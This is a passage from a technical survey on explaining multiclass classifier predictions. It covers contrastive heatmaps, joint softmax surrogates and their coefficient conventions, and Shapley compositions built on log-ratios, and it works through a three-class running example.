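When two classes are similar, the method is meant to leave out the evidence they share. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a class's raw score back to the pixels, gave nearly identical heatmaps for a network's top three classes and even for randomly chosen ones. All of them outlined the object in the foreground. Subtracting a map for the other classes removed this common outline and left the pixels that distinguished the chosen class.

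The analyst can also report the shared evidence separately, as Visser and colleagues do with $P_i$ and $Q_i$. However, the classifier's predictions determine only the sum of the two effects, not each one. In the running example, subtracting 5·x1 from every raw score changes the split for A against B from +1 and −2 to −4 and +3. The concept that looked like shared evidence for both classes now looks like evidence against both. Splitting the contrast into the two classes' probability coefficients avoids this ambiguity.

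In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (2023), Xie, Li and colleagues offer a more practical solution. They group classes that often appear together among a network's top predictions, contrast the groups, and then contrast the classes within each group. For one photograph, a network's top five classes were cello, acoustic guitar, banjo, violin and electric guitar. The first heatmap located the instrument by separating the right side of the image, which supported cello and violin, from the left side, which supported the other three. The second heatmap showed that the bottom of the instrument's body led the network to prefer cello to violin.

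In a user study of the method, participants had to match two heatmaps with two easily confused classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With separate explanations for each class, postgraduates who had trained image networks were right 45% of the time and first-year students 40%. With the two-stage contrasts, the figures were 83% and 75%. This result doesn't depend on scoring heatmaps by a probability, so it is better evidence than most for contrastive explanations. It shows that people can match the heatmaps with the right classes, but it doesn't quite show that the heatmaps are faithful to the network.

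Xie and colleagues subtracted heatmaps produced by four methods, and LIME had the worst scores on both of their measures of how well the highlighted pixels separated the classes. One possible reason is that superpixels are too coarse to capture small differences between similar objects.

### Choosing the rival

The choice of rival can reverse the sign of an attribution, as it does for x1. Xie and colleagues list five choices made in earlier work: all other classes together, any other class, the second most probable class, a class chosen by the user, and the prediction of a smaller model. The second most probable class is a common default. Van der Waa and colleagues use it but admit that it may not be the contrast the user wants.

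A one-versus-rest explanation still involves a choice of rival, but the weights in the gradient identity determine it instead of the reader. At the explained input, 88% of the weight falls on B and 12% on C. One-versus-rest contrasts A with all the other classes as a group. The difference p(A) − (p(B) + p(C)) equals 2p(A) − 1, so its coefficients are twice those for p(A), which gives −0.131 for x1. Lipton gives a reason to prefer a specific foil to "not A". An outcome could have failed to occur in many ways, so asking what would have been different if it had not occurred is often too vague to answer.

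Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, treat the choice as part of the user's question. They sort questions about image heatmaps by whether they name a rival and by whether they concern a single class or a group:

| | Single class | Group |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | Why husky? | Why dog? |
| Named rival | Why husky and not shih-tzu? | Why car and not truck? |

Questions such as "Why sports car and not other cars?" compare one class with a group of classes. If the right explanation depends on the user's question, no heatmap is right for every user, and an explanation should state which question it answers. The obvious rival for a misclassified input is the correct class, while for a low-confidence prediction it may be the runner-up. If the user hasn't said what she wants to know, the software could show contrasts with two or three plausible rivals, so that she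 can see whether the sign of any feature's weight depends on the rival chosen.

### The number of pairs

With many classes, there are too many pairs for a person to read. K − 1 contrasts determine the rest, so finding only those saves computation, but with 1,000 classes that still leaves 999 lists, which is too many to be useful to a reader.

Most contrasts between the predicted class and a rival would give nearly the same explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) computed all 999 contrasts for an image that a network classified as a bull mastiff. The contrasts with golf ball and minibus both highlighted the dog's face. Only similar classes gave distinct explanations. The contrast with boxer, a breed with a similar head, highlighted the snout. They used the gradient of the rival's log-probability with its sign reversed, which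 is close to the gradient of the raw-score difference when the predicted class has nearly all the probability. A few contrasts with similar classes and one with everything else would therefore cover most of what a reader could learn.

Grouping classes reduces the number further. For probabilities, the analyst adds up the group's outputs and treats the total as one rival. For raw scores, Xie and colleagues use the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores, which keeps the group's probability consistent with softmax. Elisha and colleagues get their groups from WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, while Xie and colleagues group classes that the classifier confuses. Grouping by confusion can find rivals that are not close in meaning. A screwdriver and a syringe are far apart in WordNet, but they look alike, and one network gave them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.38 for the same photograph.

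On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the best method from Elisha and colleagues scored 25.07 for single rivals and 5.38 for groups. These scores aren't comparable, because the group measure averages changes over many classes and halves the result, while the measure for single rivals does neither. They therefore don't support the paper's suggestion that a single class may be harder to contrast with its whole group than with one member of it. Averaging over a group does hide differences between its members. In the running example, if the reader groups B and C, the opposite effects of x1 merge into one negative number, and she no longer learns that x1 favours A over C.

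## One softmax surrogate for all classes, and the ambiguity of its coefficients

Instead of choosing between rivals, an analyst can fit a single surrogate to all the classes at once. This surrogate gives each class a linear score and passes the scores through softmax, as many classifiers do in their last step:

$$q_k(z')=\frac{e^{b_k+w_k\cdot z'}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{b_r+w_r\cdot z'}} .$$

Here $q_k(z')$ is the forecast probability of class $k$ for the copy with row $z'$, $b_k$ is the class's intercept, and $w_k$ contains its coefficients, one per feature. The forecasts always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so class C can't get a probability of −0.04, as it did from its own linear surrogate.

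### Fitting all the classes together

The fit needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},$$

which is zero when the forecasts $q$ equal the black box's probabilities $p$ and positive otherwise. For the explained input of the running example, a surrogate that gave every class one third would have a divergence of 0.66. The analyst adds up the divergences over the copies, with the usual proximity weights, and finds the intercepts and coefficients that make the total as small as possible:

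$$\min_{b,W}\;\sum_i \pi_i\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(z_i)\,\|\,q(z_i')\bigr)+\lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

$W$ contains the coefficients of all the classes, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on their size.

The principle comes from *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections* (Peltola, 2018). Its method, KL-LIME, is meant for Bayesian models, which have a distribution over parameter values instead of one fixed set. KL-LIME fits one surrogate for each set of parameters drawn from that distribution, so the spread of the coefficients across these surrogates shows how uncertain the explanation is.

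Peltola notes that the task and the surrogate can be of any kind, as long as the divergence between their predictions can be computed. This allows a softmax surrogate for many classes, but the paper's only demonstration has two. A network sorts handwritten digits into 3s and 8s, and the surrogate is a logistic regression on the pixels, fitted to 1,000 copies of the image with some pixels erased. For an 8 that the network mistook for a 3, the left side of the upper loop counted towards 8 and the right-hand parts of the digit towards 3. With two classes, one signed number per pixel is enough, so the difficulty that a third class brings does not arise.

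Peltola measures fidelity as one minus the ratio of the surrogate's divergence to that of a surrogate with no features. For the misread 8, this measure levelled off at around 0.85 as the surrogate used more pixels. In the running example, it is 0.83 for a surrogate with x2 alone, 0.16 with x1 alone and 1 with both. This single number measures fidelity across all three classes, whereas separate surrogates would each have their own R².

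Minimising the KL divergence is the same as fitting a multinomial logistic regression whose targets are probabilities instead of class labels. According to *Regularization Paths for GLMs via Coordinate Descent*, glmnet accepts a matrix of class proportions and a vector of weights, so an R user can fit the joint surrogate without writing new code.

Without a penalty, the fit's weighted average forecast for each class also equals the black box's weighted average probability, both over all the copies and over the copies that contain any given feature. So the analyst can still report changes in probability. In the running example, the average forecast for A is 0.066 lower with x1 present than with it absent, which matches x1's coefficient of −0.066 in A's linear surrogate.

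Rare classes are a weak point. If the surrogate's score for class $k$ is off by a small amount $e_k$, the divergence on that copy is about

$$\tfrac12\sum_k p_k\,(e_k-\bar e)^2,\qquad \bar e=\sum_k p_k e_k ,$$

so an error in the score of a class with a probability of 0.001 costs almost nothing. If a class is improbable on every copy, its coefficients depend largely on the penalty. A variant of *CLIMAX* that fits a logistic surrogate by cross-entropy deals with a similar problem by resampling the copies until all the classes are represented. That surrogate separates one class from the rest, however, so the forecasts for different classes need not add up to one.

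### A test on real classifiers

Zhu, Cangelosi and colleagues (2023) tested a joint softmax surrogate on text and images in *LIPEx*. They select the top five features for each class, as LIME would, and use the union of these lists for every class. Their loss is the squared Hellinger distance, $\tfrac12\sum_k(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{q_k})^2$, though they say the KL divergence would also work.

The published surrogate has no intercept, so it must give all classes the same probability when every feature is absent. This is correct in the running example, but a real classifier may strongly favour one class for an empty text. The formula also weights each copy by its cosine distance from the input, which gives the original a weight of zero and the most altered copies the largest weights. This is the reverse of LIME's rule and may be a misprint.

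On 500 inputs, the surrogate's predictions were mostly very close to the classifier's probabilities. A harder test removed the highest-ranked features and checked whether the surrogate predicted the classifier's new top class. It did for 80% to 90% of inputs when one feature was removed, and for 69% to 74% when five were. This evidence is useful because a feature list for a single class often can't show which other class would become the top class.

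The comparison with LIME is closer. Removing the five highest-ranked words changed the predicted class for 92% of newsgroup posts with the joint surrogate and 90% with LIME. For short texts labelled by emotion, the figures were 80% and 75%. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The joint surrogate took 8.7 seconds per emotion text, and LIME took 15.0 seconds for all the classes. But the joint surrogate used 1,000 copies and LIME used 5,000, so these times are little evidence that joint fitting itself is faster. With only 1,000 copies, LIME's results in the same removal test were 2 to 5 percentage points worse.

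Zhu and colleagues suggest that a softmax surrogate should suit neural networks because the raw scores of a network with the common ReLU activation are linear within small regions. Within each region, the network's probabilities are therefore the softmax of linear scores. But deleting a whole word or image segment is a larger change and may move the input into a different region.

### Many sets of coefficients, one set of forecasts

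In the running example, the joint surrogate fits perfectly because the black box's raw scores are linear. One solution copies those scores, with coefficients of 1, 2 and 0 for x1 and 3, 0 and 0 for x2. Other solutions fit equally well because the surrogate's raw scores, like the black box's, can all be shifted by the same amount without changing a forecast. The analyst can therefore add any number to all three coefficients of a feature.

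The copies therefore determine only the differences between classes, separately for each feature. To report a single set of coefficients, the analyst needs a convention. She can choose a reference class and set its coefficients to zero, or subtract each feature's mean or median over the classes. All the rows below give exactly the same forecasts:

| Convention | x1 for A, B, C | x2 for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
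| C as reference | +1, +2, 0 | +3, 0, 0 |
| B as reference | −1, 0, −2 | +3, 0, 0 |
| A as reference | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −3, −3 |
| Mean subtracted | 0, +1, −1 | +2, −1, −1 |
| Median subtracted | 0, +1, −1 | +3, 0, 0 |

A reader who looks only at A's coefficient for x1 would conclude that x1 supports A, counts against it or has no effect, depending on the row. When A is the reference class, even x2 appears to have no effect on A.

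*Multinomial Logistic Regression* (2023) favours using a reference class because it makes the coefficients unique and gives them a clear meaning. Each coefficient is a contrast between its class and the reference, so A's +1 and −1 for x1 are its contrasts with C and with B, and neither number measures the effect of x1 on A in general.

Subtracting the mean across classes gives coefficients proportional to the mean contrast described earlier, which weights every rival class equally. A zero coefficient for x1 in class A therefore doesn't mean that x1 has no effect on A's probability.

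The convention can also change which feature looks most important for a class. *Nuclear penalized multinomial regression with an application to predicting at bat outcomes* (2017) raises this concern about comparing different variables' coefficients for the same outcome. For class B, x1 has the larger coefficient when C is the reference, x2 has the larger one when A is the reference, and subtracting the mean makes the two equal in size. Zhu and colleagues rank features by their absolute coefficients for the predicted class, so their ranking also depends on a convention.

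The ambiguity does not affect comparisons between two classes on the same feature. The coefficient of x1 for A minus its coefficient for B is −1 in every row of the table, the same as the raw-score contrast in the previous section.

### How a penalty picks a convention

Analysts often don't choose a convention because the penalty determines it. Adding the same constant to a feature's coefficients for every class leaves the predictions unchanged but changes the penalty, so the fit uses the constant that minimizes the penalty. *Regularization Paths for GLMs via Coordinate Descent* proves that a squared penalty subtracts the mean of the coefficients and an absolute-value penalty subtracts their median. A mixture of the two penalties subtracts a value between the mean and the median.

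For x2, the squared coefficients add up to 9 for (3, 0, 0) and 6 for (2, −1, −1), so a squared penalty is smaller for the second set. The absolute values add up to 3 and 4, so an absolute-value penalty is smaller for the first. A larger penalty would also shrink the coefficients and change the forecasts. As the penalty's strength approaches zero, the forecasts become exact, but the two penalties still lead to different coefficients. Zhu and colleagues use a squared penalty in their surrogate, so each feature's coefficients add up to zero at the optimum, as they do in separate linear surrogates fitted to probabilities.

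From (2, −1, −1), a reader learns that x2 favours A and counts against B and C. This agrees with the probabilities, since adding x2 lowers both p(B) and p(C), but she might wrongly infer that the classifier uses x2 in B's score. From (3, 0, 0), she learns that x2 separates A from the other two classes and doesn't help to tell B from C. This explanation is shorter and closer to how this classifier works. However, adding x2 to the copy (1, 0) lowers p(B) from 0.665 to 0.117, and she might think x2 leaves p(B) unchanged.

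The documentation for a glmnet package in the programming language Racket includes an example with three classes, two features and an absolute-value penalty. One feature has coefficients of 0, 0 and +2.02, the same pattern as (3, 0, 0). According to the documentation, each class keeps only the predictor that sets it apart. This helps in reading the output, but some of the zeros are unavoidable. With an odd number of classes, the median is one of the coefficients, so every feature must have a zero for at least one class. In the running example, A gets the zero for x1 only because its coefficient was the middle one.

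If the fit uses a penalty and a reference class, its predictions depend on which class is the reference. The squared coefficients of x2 add up to 9 when C is the reference and to 18 when A is, so the same penalty shrinks the coefficients of x2 more in the second case. It is better to fit all K classes symmetrically and, if the reader wants a reference class, subtract its coefficients afterwards.

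### Matching the signs to the probabilities

None of these conventions guarantees that a feature with a positive coefficient for a class raises that class's probability. Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in multiclass additive models, where each class's score is a sum of curves, one per feature. A linear surrogate whose features are either absent or present is a simple case of such a model, because each curve is a single step.

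They drew six toy models, each with one feature and three classes. In one model all three curves rise, in another all three fall, and in a third they oscillate. Yet all six make identical predictions, in which the probability of class A rises steadily while those of B and C fall. Anyone who read the curves as trends in probability would draw a different conclusion from each model, and most of those conclusions would be wrong.

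Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms for choosing among equivalent models:

- **Monotonicity.** Wherever a class's curve rises or falls, the average log-probability of that class must not move in the opposite direction.
- **Smoothness.** The curves should have the least total variation possible, measured by squared changes, so that they contain no unnecessary jumps.

For a feature with a single step, the total variation is the sum of the squared coefficients, so choosing the coefficients by smoothness alone amounts to subtracting their mean.

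Softmax makes the monotonicity axiom achievable. Adding x1 to a copy multiplies each class's probability by $e^{\delta_k}$, where $\delta_k$ is the class's coefficient for x1, and divides it by a factor common to all classes. The classes with the largest coefficients therefore always have the largest proportional gains. Every convention ranks the classes correctly, and only the position of zero is wrong. Zero should lie between the coefficients of the classes whose probabilities rise and those of the classes whose probabilities fall.

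Their repair, Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), moves the zero there. Let $\bar\delta$ be the mean of the feature's coefficients, $\delta_+$ the smallest coefficient among the classes whose log-probability rises on average, and $\delta_-$ the largest among those whose log-probability falls. API adds

$$g=\max\bigl(-\delta_+,\;\min(-\bar\delta,\,-\delta_-)\bigr)$$

to every class's coefficient. (The published algorithm prints the curves themselves where the derivation calls for their changes.) In words, API subtracts the mean, and if that leaves a class with the wrong sign, it shifts all the coefficients just far enough to bring that class to zero. The forecasts stay the same.

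For x1 in the running example, the log-probability of B rises on average and those of A and C fall, so $\delta_+$ is 2, $\delta_-$ is 1 and the mean is also 1. This gives a shift of −1 and coefficients of (0, +1, −1). API changes nothing because subtracting the mean already puts A at zero.

If x1 adds 1.1 to A's raw score instead of 1, the coefficients become (1.1, 2, 0), with a mean of 1.033. Subtracting the mean gives A a coefficient of +0.067, even though adding x1 lowers A's probability, from 0.909 to 0.878 when x2 is present and from 0.333 to 0.264 when it is absent. API instead shifts the coefficients by −1.1, to (0, +0.9, −1.1), so A's coefficient no longer has the wrong sign.

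Taken literally, the two axioms conflict in this case. The squared coefficients add up to 2.007 after subtracting the mean and to 2.020 after API, so the smoothest version violates monotonicity. API resolves the conflict by requiring monotonicity and then making the curves as smooth as that requirement allows.

API also leaves A's coefficient at zero, although x1 lowers A's probability on every copy. API only prevents a wrong sign, so a reader could still conclude that x1 is irrelevant to A. The analyst can avoid this by reporting the average changes in log-probability, which are −0.135, +0.765 and −1.235. These differ from (1.1, 2, 0) by the same shift for every class, so they are another valid set of coefficients for the same surrogate. They are somewhat less smooth but have the right sign in every class. Like API, they depend on which copies the analyst averages over, and an average can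 hide the fact that a class's probability rises on some copies and falls on others.

### Infant mortality in twelve classes

Zhang and colleagues applied API to a model of all births in the United States in 2011, nearly four million. The twelve classes were "alive", ten specific causes of death, and death from any other cause. They first plotted the model in the usual way, with "alive" as the reference class. All eleven curves for causes of death fell as birthweight rose from 0 to 3,000 grams, and also as the Apgar score, a rating of the baby's condition five minutes after birth, rose from 0 to 9.

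A medical expert who examined the plots found them misleading and asked "why risk did not appear to differ more by cause of death". API made the differences visible. The smallest babies had a higher risk of dying from complications of preterm birth, respiratory distress and several other causes. Their risk of sudden unexpected death was only slightly higher, and their risk of a fatal accident was lower. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kg. Medical experts confirmed these patterns.

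The original plots were accurate as contrasts with survival. For the smallest babies, the probability of survival falls by a larger factor than the probability of a fatal accident, so the accident curve rises relative to "alive" even though the risk of an accident falls. The expert's question shows that a reader can mistake such a contrast for a trend in risk, but this is one person's reaction, and Zhang and colleagues did not run a controlled comparison of the two kinds of plot.

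### From additive models to local surrogates

Zhang and colleagues say that LIME would have the same problem if a user interpreted several classes together, and that API would solve it. This is true for a softmax surrogate or for linear surrogates fitted to raw scores, but not for LIME's default of fitting each class's probability. In that case zero already has a meaning, and adding the same number to every class's coefficient would change the predictions.

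No one seems to have published an attempt to use API on a local surrogate. It would take little computation, since the shift depends only on the fitted surrogate and the copies, and needs no further calls to the black box. The main decision is how to average the changes in log-probability. For a local explanation, the natural choice is the proximity weights used in the fit. It is an open question whether readers would understand the resulting lists better than those with a reference class.

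The ambiguity also appears in software for additive models. *EBM Internals*, part of InterpretML's documentation, gives a three-class example in which one feature has scores of about +13.3, +14.0 and +5.7 for the three classes when its value is below 7.25. The three probabilities can't all rise together, so these scores can't be evidence for all three classes at once, although a reader could take them that way.

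Salvadé and Hillel (2026), in *ParamBoost*, avoid the ambiguity by letting the modeller restrict a feature in their additive models to one class's score. If the feature raises that score, the probability of the class must rise too, because no other score changes. This works well when a feature concerns a single class, as x2 does in the running example, but it would distort the explanation of x1. A surrogate with x1 only in B's score could show that x1 favours B, but it would give x1 no effect on the choice between A and C, where x1 favours A.

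## Attributing the whole probability distribution with log-ratios

A softmax surrogate's predictions determine how a feature moves each class relative to the others, but they don't determine a separate number for each class. One alternative is to treat the feature's effect on the whole probability distribution as its attribution, which is then a vector with K − 1 free components for K classes. Noé and colleagues develop this idea in their paper on Shapley compositions, which extends Shapley values from single numbers to distributions.

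### Shapley values as a weighted fit

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. In an explanation, the features are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff. The calculation starts from a baseline with every feature removed and puts the features back one at a time, recording how much the output changes as each one arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

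$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{j\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where M is the number of features and $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present.

The two features in the running example can be added in two orders. Adding x1 lowers p(A) by 0.089 if it is added first and by 0.043 if it is added second, so its Shapley value for p(A) is the average, −0.066. The Shapley value of x2 is +0.599. The two values sum to 0.533, which is the rise in p(A) from the baseline (0, 0) to the explained input.

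These are also the coefficients of A's one-versus-rest surrogate, but only because there are two features. If an output is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise, a linear fit that weights all eight feature combinations equally gives each feature a coefficient of 1/4. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, which add up to the full output.

A linear fit can still produce Shapley values if it uses the right weights, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. There must be no penalty, and a copy that keeps $s$ of the M features must have the weight

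$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)} .$$

The weight is infinite for $s=0$ and $s=M$, which forces the surrogate to match the black box exactly at the baseline and at the explained input. With ten features, a copy that keeps one feature has the same weight as one that keeps nine, and 70 times the weight of one that keeps five. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more features are removed. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that this difference significantly changes how the two fits divide nonlinear effects among the features, so they can disagree even when they explain the same output.

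With several classes, the usual practice is to compute Shapley values for each class's probability separately, as Chen and Guo do.

### Adding and scaling distributions

Subtracting one probability distribution from another gives entries that add up to zero, so the result is not a distribution. Aitchison geometry, which statisticians use for data such as the proportions of chemicals in a mixture, replaces addition and scaling with operations that always return a distribution. Adding two distributions means multiplying their probabilities class by class and dividing by the total. Scaling a distribution by a number $\alpha$ means raising each probability to the power $\alpha$ and again dividing by the total. Subtraction divides the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and the uniform distribution acts as zero.

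This kind of addition is the same calculation as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior probabilities by likelihoods and rescales the result. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (Noé, 2025) uses this correspondence to extend the weight of evidence, a logarithmic comparison of two hypotheses, to any number of hypotheses. A feature's attribution can likewise be read as evidence that updates the baseline prediction.

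Logarithms turn these operations into ordinary addition and multiplication. The centred log-ratio of class $k$ is

$$c_k=\ln p_k-\frac1K\sum_{r=1}^{K}\ln p_r ,$$

its log-probability minus the average log-probability of all the classes. The K values add up to zero, so K − 1 coordinates are enough. For three classes, Noé and colleagues use

$$u_1=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\qquad u_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt6}\ln\frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_C^2}.$$

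The first compares A with B, and the second compares A and B with C. The constants in front keep distances the same as in the centred log-ratios. Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* that all coordinate systems of this kind have the same geometry and differ only by a rotation or reflection.

### Shapley compositions

A Shapley composition is a Shapley value computed with these operations. In the running example, the baseline prediction is uniform, so when x1 is added first, its contribution is the prediction for (1, 0), which is (0.245, 0.665, 0.090) for A, B and C. When x1 is added second, its contribution is the prediction for (1, 1) divided by the prediction for (0, 1) and rescaled, which gives the same distribution. The two orders gave different changes in p(A), but they agree here because the classifier's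 raw scores are additive and log-ratios preserve that additivity.

| | Distribution over A, B, C | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (0.245, 0.665, 0.090) | −0.71 | +1.22 | 1.41 |
| x2 | (0.909, 0.045, 0.045) | +2.12 | +1.22 | 2.45 |
| Prediction for (1, 1) | (0.867, 0.117, 0.016) | +1.41 | +2.45 | 2.83 |

The two attributions add up to the prediction. Multiplying them class by class gives 0.2226, 0.0301 and 0.0041, and dividing by the total of 0.2568 gives the last row. Their coordinates add up to the prediction's coordinates by ordinary addition, apart from rounding.

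Each attribution can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, with $u_1$ running to the right and $u_2$ upwards. Evidence purely for A points right and slightly up, evidence purely for B points left and slightly up, and evidence for C points straight down. The arrow for x2 points exactly towards A. The arrow for x1 is at a right angle to A's direction, halfway between the direction towards B and the direction away from C. Noé and colleagues' iris example also has three classes, so its attributions fit in a plane too.

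The effect of x1 on p(A) depends on the starting distribution, although x1's arrow stays the same. This makes the effect easy to misread, even with the whole vector available. x1's distribution gives A 0.245, which looks like evidence against A because it is less than one third, while its centred log-ratio for A is zero, which looks neutral. Yet adding x1's distribution to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) raises p(A) from 0.10 to 0.15, because x1 takes probability away from C.

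### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Noé and colleagues prove that the Shapley composition is the only attribution on the simplex that satisfies linearity, symmetry and efficiency. Linearity means combining two models combines their attributions in the same way. Symmetry means two features get the same attribution if they have the same effect in every combination with the other features. Efficiency means the attributions add up to the change from the baseline to the prediction.

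As usually defined, these three conditions also allow a trivial rule that divides the total change equally among all the features. Excluding it requires a fourth condition, that a feature that never changes the prediction gets no credit. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) include this condition in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, where they prove a similar theorem for any model with several numerical outputs. Any rule that satisfies all four conditions must treat each output separately and cannot shift credit from one output to another.

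The theorem applies to whatever numbers the analyst treats as the outputs, so the whole distribution can still be attributed. It gives a separate set of Shapley values for each class if those numbers are probabilities, and Shapley compositions if they are centred log-ratios. The conditions are the same in both cases, so which is better depends on whether a change in the prediction is best measured as a difference or as a ratio.

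Linearity also means something different for ordinary Shapley values and Shapley compositions. If an ensemble averages its members' probabilities, its ordinary Shapley values are the averages of its members' Shapley values. Shapley compositions average in this way only if the ensemble takes the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescales the results to sum to one, which is less common.

Log-ratios suit a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies a prior by one likelihood per feature, because the log-ratio of any two classes is a sum with one term per feature. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) shows that, with two classes, these terms differ from the classifier's Shapley values only by a shift that is the same for every individual.

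### Displaying more than three classes

With ten classes, a feature's attribution has nine coordinates, too many to plot in two dimensions. It can instead be shown as a bar chart of the centred log-ratios, with one bar per class. The difference between any two bars is the feature's effect on the log-ratio of those two classes.

Another option is to choose coordinates that correspond to meaningful comparisons. Yamada and colleagues build them from a tree of categories. For the guitar photograph, a tree could first separate guitars from dogs and then electric from acoustic guitars. A superpixel's attribution would have one coordinate for each split, so a reader who only wanted to know why the network predicted the wrong type of guitar could ignore the first coordinate.

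For the running example, a tree that first separates A from B and C, then B from C, gives x1 the coordinates (0, 1.41) and x2 the coordinates (2.45, 0), so each feature affects one split. But the first split compares A's probability with the geometric mean of B's and C's, not with their total. Adding x1 to the copy (0, 1) leaves A's probability at about 20 times that geometric mean, even though the combined probability of B and C rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

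Yamada and colleagues also show why the tree should not contain arbitrary splits. An older method handles only two branches at a time, so they had to divide larger groups at random. On microbe and cell data, the overlap between runs in the ten most important coordinates was at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method keeps larger groups intact, and its overlap was between 0.58 and 0.86. They suggest using it with the class hierarchies of image datasets, but practical applications to classifiers are still untested.

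### A surrogate for log-ratios

To apply the same idea to a local surrogate, the analyst replaces the K probabilities for every copy with the K centred log-ratios $c_k$ and fits each log-ratio by weighted least squares. In the earlier notation for separate surrogates, the coefficients for class $k$ are $\hat\beta_k=Mc_k$, where the matrix $M$ is the same for every class. With the Shapley weights above and no penalty, this fit returns the Shapley compositions.

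Each feature's coefficients add up to zero across the classes, as they do for surrogates fitted to probabilities, if the classes share the same copies, features and penalty. Here the $c_k$ themselves add up to zero on every copy, so the result holds even if the surrogate has no intercept.

Adding the same quantity to every raw score also doesn't change the coefficients. Yamada and colleagues prove that the centred log-ratios equal the raw scores minus their mean, so any common shift cancels.

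Finally, subtracting two classes' coefficients gives their contrast exactly:

$$\hat\beta_A-\hat\beta_B=M(c_A-c_B)=M\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

In the running example, the surrogate fits perfectly. Its coefficients, (0, +1, −1) for x1 and (+2, −1, −1) for x2, are those of the softmax surrogate with the mean subtracted. For x1, the coefficient for A minus the coefficient for B is −1, as before. With one-versus-rest log-odds surrogates, this difference is −1.64, because each surrogate compares its class with a different set of classes.

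Applying softmax to the surrogate's predictions gives valid probabilities, so the log-ratio surrogate has the same form as the joint softmax surrogate and differs only in how it measures errors. The KL divergence gives almost no weight to errors in the scores of very unlikely classes, whereas the log-ratio fit weights all classes equally, so a class with a probability of one in a million counts as much as the predicted class.

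### When improbable classes dominate

That equal weighting is the main weakness of log-ratios. If a class's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, its log-probability falls by ln 1,000, or 6.9. The change is too small for a reader to notice in the prediction, but it can dominate the explanation.

Suppose a classifier starts with probabilities of about 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.000001 for C. Feature f raises A to 0.9, lowers B to 0.1 and leaves C unchanged. Feature g lowers C to 0.000000001 and leaves A and B almost unchanged.

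| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any probability | 0.4 | 0.000001 |
| Change in A's centred log-ratio | +0.93 | +2.30 |
| Length of the log-ratio arrow | 1.61 | 5.64 |
| Fisher–Rao distance | 0.93 | 0.002 |

g's arrow is 3.5 times as long as f's, which makes g look 3.5 times as important. g also comes first in the list for A, although it has almost no effect on A's probability. Only these summaries are misleading. The contrast between A and B is still correct, because g's coefficients for the two classes are equal and cancel.

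With 1,000 classes, a single improbable class has little effect on the other lists, because centring spreads its change of 6.9 over all the classes and adds only 0.007 to A's log-ratio. But if a feature makes 998 improbable classes a thousand times less probable, A's log-ratio rises by 6.9. This could realistically happen, because classifiers with many classes often give tiny probabilities to many of them.

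Yamada and colleagues argue that Aitchison geometry is "not a modeling choice", because it is the only structure that fits data in which only ratios matter. This is a good argument for mixtures, where the total amount is arbitrary, but it is less convincing for classifiers, because a reader weighing the consequences of different outcomes needs the probabilities themselves. A fall from one in a million to one in a billion may matter greatly if the class is a catastrophic failure, provided the classifier's tiny probabilities are reliable.

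As with log-odds, the analyst must replace any probability of exactly zero with a small number, and the choice of number affects the result. Using 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶ lowers the log-probability by 13.8.

The simplest remedy is to merge the improbable classes before taking logarithms. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, do this for an ImageNet classifier, keeping the 25 most probable classes and combining the rest into "other". If "other" is itself extremely improbable, merging doesn't help, but the analyst can leave it out and explain only the ratios among the remaining classes.

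*FRInGe* (2026) instead measures movement between predictions by Fisher–Rao distance, which depends on the square roots of the probabilities rather than their logarithms. By this measure, f moves the prediction almost 500 times as far as g (last row of the table). FRInGe adds up gradients along a path from the uniform distribution to the actual prediction, so unlike a local surrogate, it needs access to the network's gradients.

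### Measuring size without direction

A simpler way to explain a whole distribution is to measure how far each feature moves it. Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021) examine several versions of this approach in *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*. One replaces each difference in the Shapley formula with the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the feature. In the running example, this gives 0.160 for x1 and 0.799 for x2. These values are never negative, and they don't satisfy efficiency, because they add up to 0.958 while the divergence of the final prediction from the baseline is 0.658.

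Utkin and colleagues prefer to measure how much closer each feature brings the prediction to its final value. If $P_S$ is the prediction with the features in $S$ and $P_N$ the prediction with all of them, feature $j$ contributes

$$D(P_S,P_N)-D(P_{S\cup\{j\}},P_N),$$

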